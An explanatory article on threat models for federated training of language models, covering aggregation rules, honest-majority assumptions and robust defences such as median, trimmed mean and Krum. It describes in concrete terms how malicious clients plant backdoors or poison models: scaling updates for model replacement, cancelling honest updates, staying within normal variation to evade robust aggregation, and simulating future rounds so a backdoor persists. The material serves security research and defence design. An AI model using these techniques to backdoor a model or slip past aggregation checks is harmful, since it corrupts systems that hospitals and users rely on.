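# Threat models for federated learning with language models: honest majorities and what the adversary can do

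## Federated training of language models and what a threat model states

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central computer, the server, only the resulting change to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This change is the client's update. The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared model and sends it back to the clients.

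McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. What people type on their phones is useful for training a language model (a model that predicts text) because chat messages differ a good deal from Wikipedia and other public writing. But what they type also includes passwords and private conversations.

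Keeping the training data with the clients creates security problems. The server cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all, and the clients cannot see what the server does with their updates. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that "some trust of the server" was still necessary, and they left clients that send corrupted updates out of scope. Anyone who claims that a federated system is secure has to state a threat model, meaning their assumptions about what the clients and the server do.

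### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects the clients that will take part in this round, the cohort. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Each client in the cohort downloads the current parameters and a training program.
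3. Each client runs the program on its own data, which produces its update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them. It may stop waiting for slow clients once enough have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

The function that turns many updates into one is the aggregation rule. The plain version is a weighted average, in which a client with more data counts for more. Let $w_t$ be the shared parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ the cohort, $n_k$ the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ the total over the cohort. Client $k$'s update $\Delta_k$ is its parameters after local training minus $w_t$. Then

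$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

McMahan and colleagues average the clients' whole models instead of the updates, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one. Suppose two clients hold 100 and 300 examples, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If their updates to a parameter are +0.4 and −0.2, the server changes that parameter by 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2 = −0.05.

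This formula does not test whether an update is plausible. The weights also depend on each client's example count, which the server usually has to take from the client. If ten clients hold 1,000 examples each and one of them claims 9,000, its share of the average rises from 10% to 50%. A system can prevent this by weighting every client equally, but the content of the updates remains unchecked.

### Phones, organisations and open pre-training

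Avent and colleagues call a federation of consumer devices "cross-device". They give a typical population of a million to ten billion devices, with the server selecting 50 to 5,000 for each round, and they expect 5% or more of those to drop out before the round ends. Most devices take part in a given training task once, if at all.

The best-documented example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty language models that Google trained on users' phones, with at least 6,500 phones in each round and an estimated population of 0.8 to 16.6 million phones per model. These models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, and they suggest the next word or rank candidate words.

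Google has since changed the design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system in which phones encrypt and upload their training data instead of computing updates. The training runs on servers inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that hide their memory from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running. The models are still small, with at most 10 million parameters so far. Google still calls this federated learning, but a threat model for it has to cover the sealed hardware and no longer includes updates sent by phones.

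A federation of organisations is called cross-silo. According to Avent and colleagues, it usually has 2 to 100 clients, such as hospitals or banks, which are almost always available and can be identified by name by the server. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) write in *Back to the Drawing Board* that all the clients take part in every round and are bound by contracts. This is the natural setting for fine-tuning, in which the participants take a large model that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own task.

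Fine-tuning every parameter of such a model would require each client to send gigabytes per round, so federations commonly use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ is $d \times m$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times m$, where the rank $r$ is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-4 pair has 32,768, fewer by a factor of 512. The clients train and send only these pairs, called LoRA adapters, and the server combines them. If the server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products. For example, with $1 \times 1$ matrices, a client with $A = B = 1$ and a client with $A = B = 3$ have corrections of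 1 and 9, which average to 5, but the averaged factors give 2 × 2 = 4.

Pre-training is the earlier and far more expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of general text. Some groups now spread it over the internet, and in permissionless runs anyone with suitable hardware may join without vetting. A client here is a group of GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. The number of clients varies but is usually closer to tens than to thousands, since each needs enough hardware to train a share of a model with billions of parameters. The clients are few and powerful, as in a cross-silo federation, but like phones they are unknown to the server, so these runs fit neither of the two categories well. The training text is usually public, so the main concern is damage to the model.

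### The five entries of a threat model

*Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a blog post from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes a threat model as the definition of the kinds of attacker that a system can defend against. For a federated system, the definition needs five entries: which parties may misbehave, how many may do so, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Shejwalkar and colleagues cover much the same material under three headings (objective, knowledge and capability). A separate entry for the number of misbehaving parties is useful because many defences depend on it.

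A party can be honest, honest-but-curious or malicious. An honest party follows the protocol and does not try to learn more than the protocol gives it. An honest-but-curious party, also called semi-honest, follows the protocol too, but tries to work out private data from the messages it sees. A malicious party, called Byzantine in distributed computing, may deviate from the protocol in any way. An observer cannot tell an honest party from an honest-but-curious one by their messages, because both send exactly what they should.

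The labels apply to clients and servers separately. Xu and colleagues, for instance, state that they assume an honest-but-curious server. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the server as trustworthy in most cases but notes that it may be curious or hijacked.

A client is honest if it follows the protocol, so an honest client can still hold bad data without knowing it. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, study a threat model in which every client and server is honest, and the adversary is an outsider who plants examples in the public or crowd-sourced text that the clients train on.

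A threat model states how many parties the adversary controls, either as a count or as a fraction. An honest majority means that the adversary controls fewer than half of the parties, but the phrase is ambiguous unless the threat model specifies which parties are counted. For example, an honest majority among all registered phones is a different assumption from an honest majority in every cohort.

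An adversary may want to attack the model or somebody's privacy. Attacks on the model may lower its accuracy across the board or install a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the adversary has chosen. The adversary can do either by altering a client's training data (data poisoning) or by choosing the client's update directly (model poisoning). Attacks on privacy try to recover somebody's data without changing the model. McMahan and colleagues gave an early example. In a simple model with one input per word of the vocabulary, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient (the direction in which its data would move the parameters) reveal exactly which words the user typed. The sum of many clients' gradients for a dense neural network is harder to attack, though they noted that attacks are still possible.

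The term "malicious client" has more than one meaning. In research on poisoning, it means a client that corrupts the model. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), which proposes a protocol for combining updates privately, also allows for malicious clients, but these help the server obtain the update of a client it has singled out. A defence against one kind of malicious client may do nothing against the other.

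A threat model specifies what the adversary knows. Li and colleagues distinguish an adversary with no access to the model (black box), one that can inspect some version of it, possibly an old one (grey box), and one that can inspect the current round's parameters (white box). Knowledge of the aggregation rule matters too, since an attacker who knows how the server screens updates can design an update that passes.

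Avent and colleagues ask what an adversary can do, including how often it can take part in training, whether it can coordinate with other adversaries, and whether it can change its attack as training goes on.

A security guarantee holds only under the assumptions in these entries. Avent and colleagues illustrate this with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result depends very little on any one client's data. A smaller value of its parameter ε means stronger privacy. A system might guarantee some ε against an adversary that sees everything on the server and controls up to a fraction γ of the clients. If the adversary controls more than γ, the guarantee may weaken to a larger ε or disappear.

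It is often hard to tell which threat model is realistic, and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns that a wrong choice can leave a deployed system without adequate defences. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool told the unit that the field still lacked a formal model for describing the different assumptions, which made defences hard to compare.

### Ten hospitals and one server

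The following example illustrates each entry. Ten hospitals want a language model that drafts discharge letters from clinical notes. None may share its patients' notes, so they fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model together through one server, which a contractor runs. In each round, every hospital trains rank-4 LoRA adapters with one pass over its own notes. All ten take part in all 100 rounds, and the server weights them equally.

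This setup follows the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, who fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models across ten clients on question-answering data, but it uses a medical task, equal weights and a slightly larger model. The starting threat model is as follows.

| Entry | Hospitals | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Which parties | Some may be malicious | Honest-but-curious |
| How many | One of the ten | The only server |
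| What they want | A backdoor: when a certain phrase appears in a note, the letter recommends a certain drug | The text of patients' notes |
| What they know | The original model, the shared adapters in every round, the aggregation rule and their own notes | Every update in every round, and which hospital sent it |
| What they can do | Change their own notes or their own update in any round | Read, store and analyse what arrives |

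The threat model in the table also assumes that the malicious hospital cannot see or alter what the other nine send and does not cooperate with the server. The server combines the updates correctly and sends every hospital the same adapters.

One malicious client has far more influence here than it would in training a phone keyboard model. The malicious hospital is one of ten clients and takes part in all 100 rounds. Daly and colleagues report that a Japanese keyboard model in the older Google system took 3,000 rounds with a cohort of 6,500, and that 8.5 million phones contributed. Those rounds had 19.5 million places in total, so the average contributing phone took part a little over twice, each time as one of 6,500 clients.

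The second entry is also coarse. Of the ten hospitals, the honest ones are a majority if four are malicious but not if five are. That threshold has no special significance for the privacy of the notes, however. Suppose the hospitals use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. If nine hospitals give the server their own updates, it can subtract them from the sum to recover the tenth. A malicious server may be able to learn about the data even without help from any hospital. *Setup Once, Secure Always* considers a server that sends different parameters to different clients and infers information about their data from differences in their updates.

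## What malicious clients are assumed to want, know and control

The malicious hospital in the example wants a backdoor, sees the shared adapters in every round and can write its own update. Papers on poisoning differ in all three assumptions, and an attack that works under one set often fails under another. To compare these assumptions, Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an adversary by its goal, its knowledge, its access to the clients it has compromised and the timing of its attack.

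### Goals

An adversary attacking a model's integrity wants errors on inputs it has prepared, while the model works normally for everyone else. An adversary attacking availability wants the model to fail ordinary users on ordinary inputs. In either case, the adversary may want errors on a chosen set of inputs or on nearly all of them, and may want one particular wrong answer or accept any.

The malicious hospital's backdoor makes the model give one particular answer (a certain drug) on a chosen set of inputs (notes with a certain phrase). If the hospital only wanted to make everyone's discharge letters worse, any error on any note would serve that goal. An attack with this broader goal is called untargeted poisoning.

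Backdoors also differ in who supplies the trigger. If the trigger is an odd string of characters, the adversary has to get it into a note, but if it is a phrase doctors already write, the adversary need do nothing more. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls the second kind a semantic backdoor. In one of the paper's tests, a next-word predictor for Reddit posts learned to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

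Researchers disagree about which goals deserve attention. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, saw little point in wrecking the training, because the attacker gains nothing from it later and the server would notice and react. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a subtler attack that holds a model to 78 to 82% accuracy when it could have reached 85%. The operator has no benchmark that would reveal the loss, and a competitor may profit from it.

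Results for one attack goal do not carry over to another. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that clients with mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, but mislabelling meant to lower overall accuracy has little or no effect even without defences.

### Knowledge, access and timing

The scheme describes what the adversary knows about the model and the clients' data. The adversary either cannot see the model or knows its parameters and outputs in every round for which the server selects at least one compromised client. It knows either every client's data or only the compromised clients' data. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only the second case because they think access to everyone's data is impractical.

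Model poisoning requires more access than data poisoning. The adversary has to break into a client and take over its training software to choose the client's update directly. Data poisoning only requires getting bad examples into the client's training set, so the adversary can reach more clients for the same effort. In either case, it may act once, before training starts, or in every round, adapting as it goes.

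Two kinds of access, two levels of knowledge and two attack timings give eight combinations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of them realistic for untargeted attacks.

| Access | Sight of the model | Timing | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | None | Once, or every round | No: whoever controls the client's software also sees the model |
| Model poisoning | Full | Once | No: the adversary could do more damage by attacking in every round |
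| Model poisoning | Full | Every round | Yes |
| Data poisoning | None | Once | Yes |
| Data poisoning | None | Every round | No: without seeing the model, the adversary has nothing to adapt to |
| Data poisoning | Full | Once, or every round | No: the adversary could poison the model directly, which is stronger |

Their reasons for dropping the other six fit phones better than organisations. A phone trains a different model from the one its keyboard uses, so a user cannot study the model in training by typing, and only phones in the cohort receive its newest version. An adversary that sees this model regularly must therefore have broken into many phones, and can also write their updates. In the hospital federation, the server sends the adapters to all ten clients in every round. An employee who can read the adapters and edit notes could therefore poison the data with full sight of the model,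 even without being able to change the training software. A threat model for hospitals should not rule this out.

### Why a chosen update can do more than poisoned data

A client that trains as prescribed can only send an update that some training data could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. A client that writes its own update can send a gradient of 7, which no data could produce.

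The same restriction applies to language models. Suppose the last layer of a next-word predictor has a bias, an adjustable constant, for each word in the vocabulary. If the model gives a word probability $p$, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to that word's bias is $p - 1$ if the word is correct and $p$ otherwise, so it always lies between −1 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and ten plain gradient steps, no text can move the bias by more than 1, but a client under the adversary's control can report a change of 1,000.

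Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. An adversary who chose the updates that compromised participants sent needed 8 of them to make the backdoor work half the time, compared with 400 for an adversary who only poisoned their data.

However, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that data poisoning can reproduce any attack by chosen gradients in a class of personalised systems, where clients learn their own models while also learning from each other. The systems must have a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, roughly that a client with enough honest data will very likely end up with an accurate model. In the construction, as described in the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), the attacker makes up random inputs and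 labels them as the model it wants would. A system that learns reliably from honest data will then learn the attacker's model from the made-up data. Farhadkhani and colleagues' attack succeeded in tests on linear regression and classification.

This is consistent with the bias example, where the limit applies to a single round of training and not to the combined effect of many rounds. The attacker also needs enough made-up examples, so a server could probably weaken the attack by limiting how much data each client may use.

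More access does not guarantee a better attack either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets. A plain data-poisoning backdoor averaged a 73% success rate on one dataset and 74% on the other. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, which also manipulates the update, averaged 58% and 57%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the careful tuning that elaborate attacks need. An adversary who controls the update could also send the data-poisoned one, so these figures measure the attacks researchers have designed, not the limits of that control.

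### Scaling one's own update

Most threat models grant the adversary further powers that the four dimensions do not settle. The simplest is to send an update much larger than training would produce. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used it for an attack that they call model replacement. Suppose the server averages $m$ updates with equal weights, and the attacker wants the shared model to become $X$. It sends $m(X - w_t)$, and the average becomes

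$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \text{ honest}} \Delta_k .$$

Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel, so the result is close to $X$. In the hospital federation, an attacker that wants to raise a parameter by 0.3 sends +3.0. If the other nine updates add up to −0.1, the parameter rises by 0.29.

With this attack, one participant selected in a single round could bring the backdoor to 100% accuracy. But the attacker needs a fair estimate of the scaling factor, which depends on the number of clients and the server's settings. Zhang and colleagues note that clients usually know neither.

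To counter scaling, the server can use norm bounding, which shrinks any update whose length (norm) exceeds a threshold. If the threshold in the example is 0.4, the server cuts +3.0 to +0.4, and the attacker moves the parameter by only 0.04. According to *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), industrial systems have widely adopted norm bounding, so an attack that relies on unlimited scaling mainly demonstrates the weakness of plain averaging.

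### Seeing the honest updates

An attacker that sees the other clients' updates before it sends its own can cancel them exactly. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, give the formula. If client $k$ has weight $\alpha_k$ and the attacker is client $m$, it can make the weighted sum equal any target $T$ by sending

$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{\alpha_m}\Big(T - \sum_{k \neq m} \alpha_k \Delta_k\Big).$$

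They call it unrealistic for an attacker to see the other clients' updates in a typical federation, where clients send them over encrypted connections. But an attacker can often learn the sum of the others' updates one round late. If averaging ten hospitals' updates raised a parameter by 0.02 in the last round, those updates added up to 0.2. A hospital that sent +0.05 then knows the other nine contributed +0.15. Near the end of training, updates change little from round to round, so last round's sum is a good estimate of the next.

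An attacker may also have partial knowledge of the honest clients. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), a study of systems in which clients add noise to their own reports, distinguishes attackers that know both the number of honest clients and their reports, attackers that know only the number, and attackers that know neither. An attacker that knows neither cannot estimate the loss over the whole federation, so it must use the loss on its own clients' data.

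Baruch and colleagues showed that an attacker does not always need to see the honest updates. Defences at the time claimed to withstand an attacker that knew every participant's data, but the attacker in their paper knew only the data of the participants it controlled. If all participants draw their data from the same distribution, the attacker can use the data it has to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter. It then shifts every parameter by a small multiple of σ, which looks like ordinary variation.

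Their worked example has 50 participants, 24 of them corrupt, and a server that takes the median of each parameter. If two honest values lie above the attacker's value, 26 of the 50 are at or above it and it becomes the median. To find a value that two honest participants will probably exceed, Baruch and colleagues take the point that cuts off the top 4% (two of 50) of a normal distribution, μ + 1.75σ. This is slightly too far out, because only 26 participants are honest and 4% of them is about one. The version of the formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper counts only the honest participants and gives about 1.43σ.

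In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, corrupting 20% of the participants was enough to cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. The attackers used the corrupted participants' data to estimate the updates honest participants would send. That estimate would be less accurate if participants' data differed, as it might between hospitals with different specialities or phone users with different habits.

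### Collusion

Baruch and colleagues' attack also requires the corrupt participants to share what they know and send the same values. Many threat models allow this. Shejwalkar and colleagues let compromised clients exchange data and updates, and *FLAegis* (2025), which proposes a defence, lets malicious clients see each other's updates but not those of honest clients.

Collusion gives the attacker a larger sample for its estimates and more weight behind a single value. It can also make the attack detectable, because colluding clients tend to send nearly identical updates. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, explain that this has led to defences with opposite assumptions. Some discard the updates that differ most from the rest, assuming that honest clients resemble each other, while others penalise the updates that are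 most alike, assuming that they come from colluders. Simply combining the two would throw out honest updates under either kind of attack.

Wan and colleagues avoid the problem by using a fixed limit. They compute the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, and reject both updates in any pair above 0.8. They argue that honest updates are not this similar even when clients have similar data. The server then looks for outliers among the remaining updates.

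### Knowing the aggregation rule

An attacker that knows how the server combines updates can test candidate updates on a copy of the rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues built such an attack, which first trains the model to increase its error on good data. It then tries different scaling factors for the resulting update and keeps the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest average. Against Multi-Krum, which averages a selection of updates that lie close to their neighbours, it looks for the largest factor at which the rule still accepts all the poisoned updates.

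Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the threshold for norm bounding, citing Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. This is a sensible precaution for a defence, but it may overstate what real attackers know. Attackers can sometimes manage without this knowledge. Baruch and colleagues used the same values against all three defences they analysed, and Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker picks a rule at random if they do not know the real one.

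### Taking part in every round

A server with many clients usually picks the clients for each round at random, yet attack papers often let the adversary choose which rounds it joins. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) criticises this as a gross overestimate of what an attacker can do. Suppose an adversary controls one of 10,000 clients and the server draws 100 per round. That client takes part in one round in 100 on average, and its chance of being drawn in five given consecutive rounds is one in ten billion.

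Regular participation matters because honest updates gradually erase a backdoor, especially if norm bounding keeps each malicious update small. Wen and colleagues designed an attack for an adversary that has few chances to send updates. The adversary controls one client at a time and knows only that client's data. Before sending an update, it simulates the next few rounds, using samples of its own data to represent the other clients, and adjusts the update until the backdoor survives the simulated averaging.

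In one experiment the attacker submitted 100 of about 20,000 total updates, at random points in the first 500 rounds. At the end of training the backdoor still worked on 60% of triggered inputs, compared with 20% for a baseline attack that ignored what other clients would do next. The simulation also helped an attacker who participated often. When the attacker struck in 50 consecutive rounds on next-word prediction, backdoor accuracy after the first attack averaged 29%, compared with 12% for the baseline.

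### Does more knowledge mean more damage?

How much harm an attack does depends on the defence. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy averaged over all their defences. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it fell from 71% without an attack to 50% when malicious clients sent random noise. It fell only to 66% under a more sophisticated attack, which uses the honest updates to find the most harmful update that still lies within their normal spread. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the sophisticated attack did more damage, with accuracy at 60% compared with 67% under noise.

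These averages mix defences of very different strength. Zhang and colleagues note that rules based on robust statistics, such as the median, can deal with plain noise, while simpler outlier detection may not. A cautious attack does somewhat less damage so that it can pass a check that many servers do not make. *XFED* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that does not use collusion, knowledge of the aggregation rule or other clients' updates. The attacker has only the compromised device's data and training code, and the models that the server sends it.

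### Why attack and defence papers talk past each other

*XFED* stresses how restricted its attacker is, while Wan and colleagues adopt what they call a "strong attack model" for their defence. Both choices make sense because the two papers make claims of different logical form. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of actions the threat model allows the adversary to take.

- **Defence:** for every attack in $\mathcal{A}$, the damage stays below some limit.
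- **Attack:** for at least one attack in $\mathcal{A}$, the damage exceeds the limit.

A defence that holds for a set $\mathcal{A}$ also holds for every subset of it, so a defence result is stronger when the adversary is more capable. The reverse is true of attacks, because an attack that succeeds within $\mathcal{A}$ also succeeds within any larger set that contains it. An attack result is therefore stronger when the adversary is less capable. It is reasonable to test a defence against an adversary who takes part in every round, but an attack tested only under that assumption does little to show that a phone keyboard is in danger.

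Defences can reduce a model's accuracy, which gives their designers a reason not to assume the strongest possible adversary. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, with 1,000 clients, dissimilar data and no attack, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Krum, a robust rule that keeps only one client's update per round, reached 46.9%.

An attack refutes a defence only if its adversary falls within the defence's threat model and both papers measure the same kind of damage. Baruch and colleagues met the first condition, since their adversary knew much less than the all-knowing one that the defences they attacked claimed to resist. The second condition is easier to miss. They point out that Krum came with a proof that training converges, or settles on a model, but that this model may be useless, so an attack that produces a useless model does not contradict the proof.

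Wan and colleagues' defence and Wen and colleagues' attack assume adversaries with different powers and goals, so the two papers can both be right. Wan and colleagues allow the adversary to control several clients, coordinate them and see honest updates. They report higher accuracy than five earlier defences on three image datasets, against four attacks meant to lower accuracy. Wen and colleagues' adversary has far less power, but it wants to plant a backdoor while keeping the model's accuracy intact, so a defence that preserves accuracy may or may not stop it. Their claim is also limited to servers that use norm bounding, and they report that the attack does not break other defences. Finding out whether Wan and colleagues' defence stops this attack would require running the two together and counting how often the trigger works.

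## Why defences assume that most clients are honest

A defence has to hold against every attack that its threat model allows. No aggregation rule can do this if the adversary may control half of the clients, because the server cannot tell which half is honest. The defence in *ProDiGy* (2025) allows for an adversary that knows the aggregation rule, sees every honest update and coordinates all the malicious clients, but it still assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

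Suppose the server combines updates from $n$ clients in a round, and $f$ of those clients are malicious. The clients in that round have an honest majority if $f < n/2$.

### Two cases the server cannot tell apart

Suppose ten clients each send one number. Five send $a$ and five send $b$. If the clients that sent $a$ are honest, the right answer is $a$, and if the clients that sent $b$ are honest, it is $b$. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so its rule gives the same output $x$. Since

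$$|x-a| + |x-b| \ge |a-b|,$$

the rule errs by at least half the gap in one of the two cases. With $a = 1$ and $b = -20$, the best compromise is −9.5, which is wrong by 10.5 whichever half is honest. The adversary chooses its own number, so it can make the gap as wide as it likes.

The argument also applies when most clients are malicious. If six of the ten are malicious, four of them can send $b$ while the other two send anything, and the server cannot tell the four honest clients from the four that imitate an honest group. Choosing the output at random does not help, because the output has the same probabilities in both cases and so the inequality holds for the average errors. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, state the result for training as a whole: if $f \ge n/2$, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a model within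 any fixed distance of the one that the honest clients' data would produce.

The argument assumes that the server has no basis for trust other than the updates. If the server had its own reliable data, it could test whether $a$ or $b$ improves the model, and some defences that work without an honest majority rely on such data. The argument also assumes that honest clients could send either $a$ or $b$. If the server knew that every honest value lies between 0.8 and 1.2, it could discard −20, and the argument would show only that an error of 0.2 is unavoidable. But the server rarely knows the honest range, because the clients' data are private.

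Liu and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy. Their algorithms can also run without a server, with clients exchanging messages directly, but the standard method for this requires that fewer than a third of the clients be malicious. Systems that split the aggregation between several servers may need a separate assumption that most of those servers are honest.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

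When most clients are honest, the server can use a rule that keeps extreme values from dominating the result. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.014, and three malicious clients each send −20. The plain mean of all ten values is −5.29.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that treat each parameter separately:

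- **Coordinate-wise median:** for each parameter, the server sorts the $n$ values and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even. In the example this gives (0.9 + 1.0)/2 = 0.95.
- **Coordinate-wise trimmed mean:** for each parameter, the server removes an equal number of values from each end and averages the rest. To withstand $f$ malicious clients it removes $f$ from each end, which requires $n > 2f$. Removing three from each end leaves 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.925.

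Any value that remains after trimming has at least $f$ values below it and $f$ above it. Only $f$ clients are malicious, so the remaining value must lie within the range of the honest values. The median stays in that range for the same reason, as long as most clients are honest. In the example, the median is −20 with six malicious and four honest clients. With five of each, it is halfway between −20 and the lowest honest value.

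*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, which selects one client's whole update. The paper starts from a simpler rule, which selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two malicious clients can defeat that rule, because one can shift the average away from the honest updates while the other submits the shifted average as its own update. If two of the three malicious clients in the example send −20 and the third sends −3.66, then −3.66 is the average of all ten values, and the simple rule selects it.

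Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. It gives client $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other clients whose updates lie closest to $\Delta_i$, and selects the update with the lowest score. With $n = 10$ and $f = 3$, each client has five neighbours. When the malicious clients all send −20, each has only two neighbours with the same value and three honest ones far away, for a score of about 1,310. The honest clients that sent 1.0 and those that sent 1.1 tie at 0.07, and Krum takes whichever comes first in its numbering.

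The proof for Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, so that any client's $n-f-2$ neighbours include at least one honest client even if all $f$ malicious clients are among them. Ten clients can therefore include at most three malicious ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that counts one more neighbour and tolerates any $f < n/2$.

Multi-Krum averages the updates with the lowest scores instead of taking only one. Averaging seven updates in the example recovers the honest mean of 1.014 exactly. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, note that practitioners prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, although nobody had proved it robust before this work.

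### What the theorems promise

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient, so following it reduces the loss. They assume that honest clients compute independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient, and that the noise in these estimates is small compared with the gradient's length. For ten clients with three malicious, by their formula, the noise must be less than about 11% of that length. If the noise were as large as the gradient, each client would need a batch of data more than 83 times as large to meet this condition. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks near a good model but the noise may not.

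When the noise is large, the median can have the wrong sign even if most clients are honest. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction. The median is still within the range of the honest values, but that range includes values on both sides of zero.

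Yin and colleagues give a statistical guarantee. Suppose every client holds $s$ examples from the same distribution and a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ clients is malicious. For losses with a single well-defined minimum (strongly convex losses), gradient descent with the trimmed mean reaches a model whose error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. They also show that no algorithm can do better than this order. The median has an additional term of order $1/s$, which matters only when clients hold few examples relative to their number.

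With 10 clients and $\alpha = 0.3$, the two terms in the formula's brackets are 0.3 and 0.32. With 10,000 clients they are 0.3 and 0.01, so almost all of the remaining error comes from the malicious share, and adding clients would hardly reduce it if that share stayed the same. More data per client would reduce the error, because honest clients with more data from the same distribution send more similar updates, and a malicious update must then be closer to them to avoid detection.

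This guarantee treats the number of parameters as fixed and requires the gradient noise to be well behaved in every coordinate. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that under a weaker assumption, a limit on the noise in every direction, the coordinate-wise rules can be worse than the best possible rule by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Small errors in each coordinate can add up to a large error in the whole update. For a single rank-4 LoRA pair with 32,768 entries, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 181.

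None of these theorems directly addresses backdoors. *Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) describes the usual adversary as one that controls a fraction of the clients, knows everything, has unlimited computing power and wants to disable learning. Keeping the aggregate provably close to the honest average limits that kind of damage, but a change small enough to stay within the limit may be enough to plant a backdoor.

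### What a minority can still do

An adversary with fewer than half of the clients can still cause an unavoidable error if the honest clients disagree. Suppose three of ten clients send −1, four send 0 and three send +1, and the server knows that three are malicious. The honest average is 3/7 if the clients that sent −1 are malicious, and −3/7 if those that sent +1 are. The server receives the same values in both cases, so any aggregation rule is off by at least 3/7 (about 0.43) in one of them.

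Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general condition. An algorithm can guarantee a model within distance ε of the right one only if the best model for any $n-f$ clients lies within ε of the best model for any $n-2f$ of those clients. With ten clients, three of them malicious, dropping three clients from any group of seven must hardly change the best model. If the condition holds, an algorithm can guarantee a model within 2ε. Their method compares the best models for all these groups and chooses the group of $n-f$ clients whose best model changes least when $f$ of them are removed. They acknowledge that this takes too much computation to be practical. Even ten clients form 120 groups of seven, each with 35 subgroups of four.

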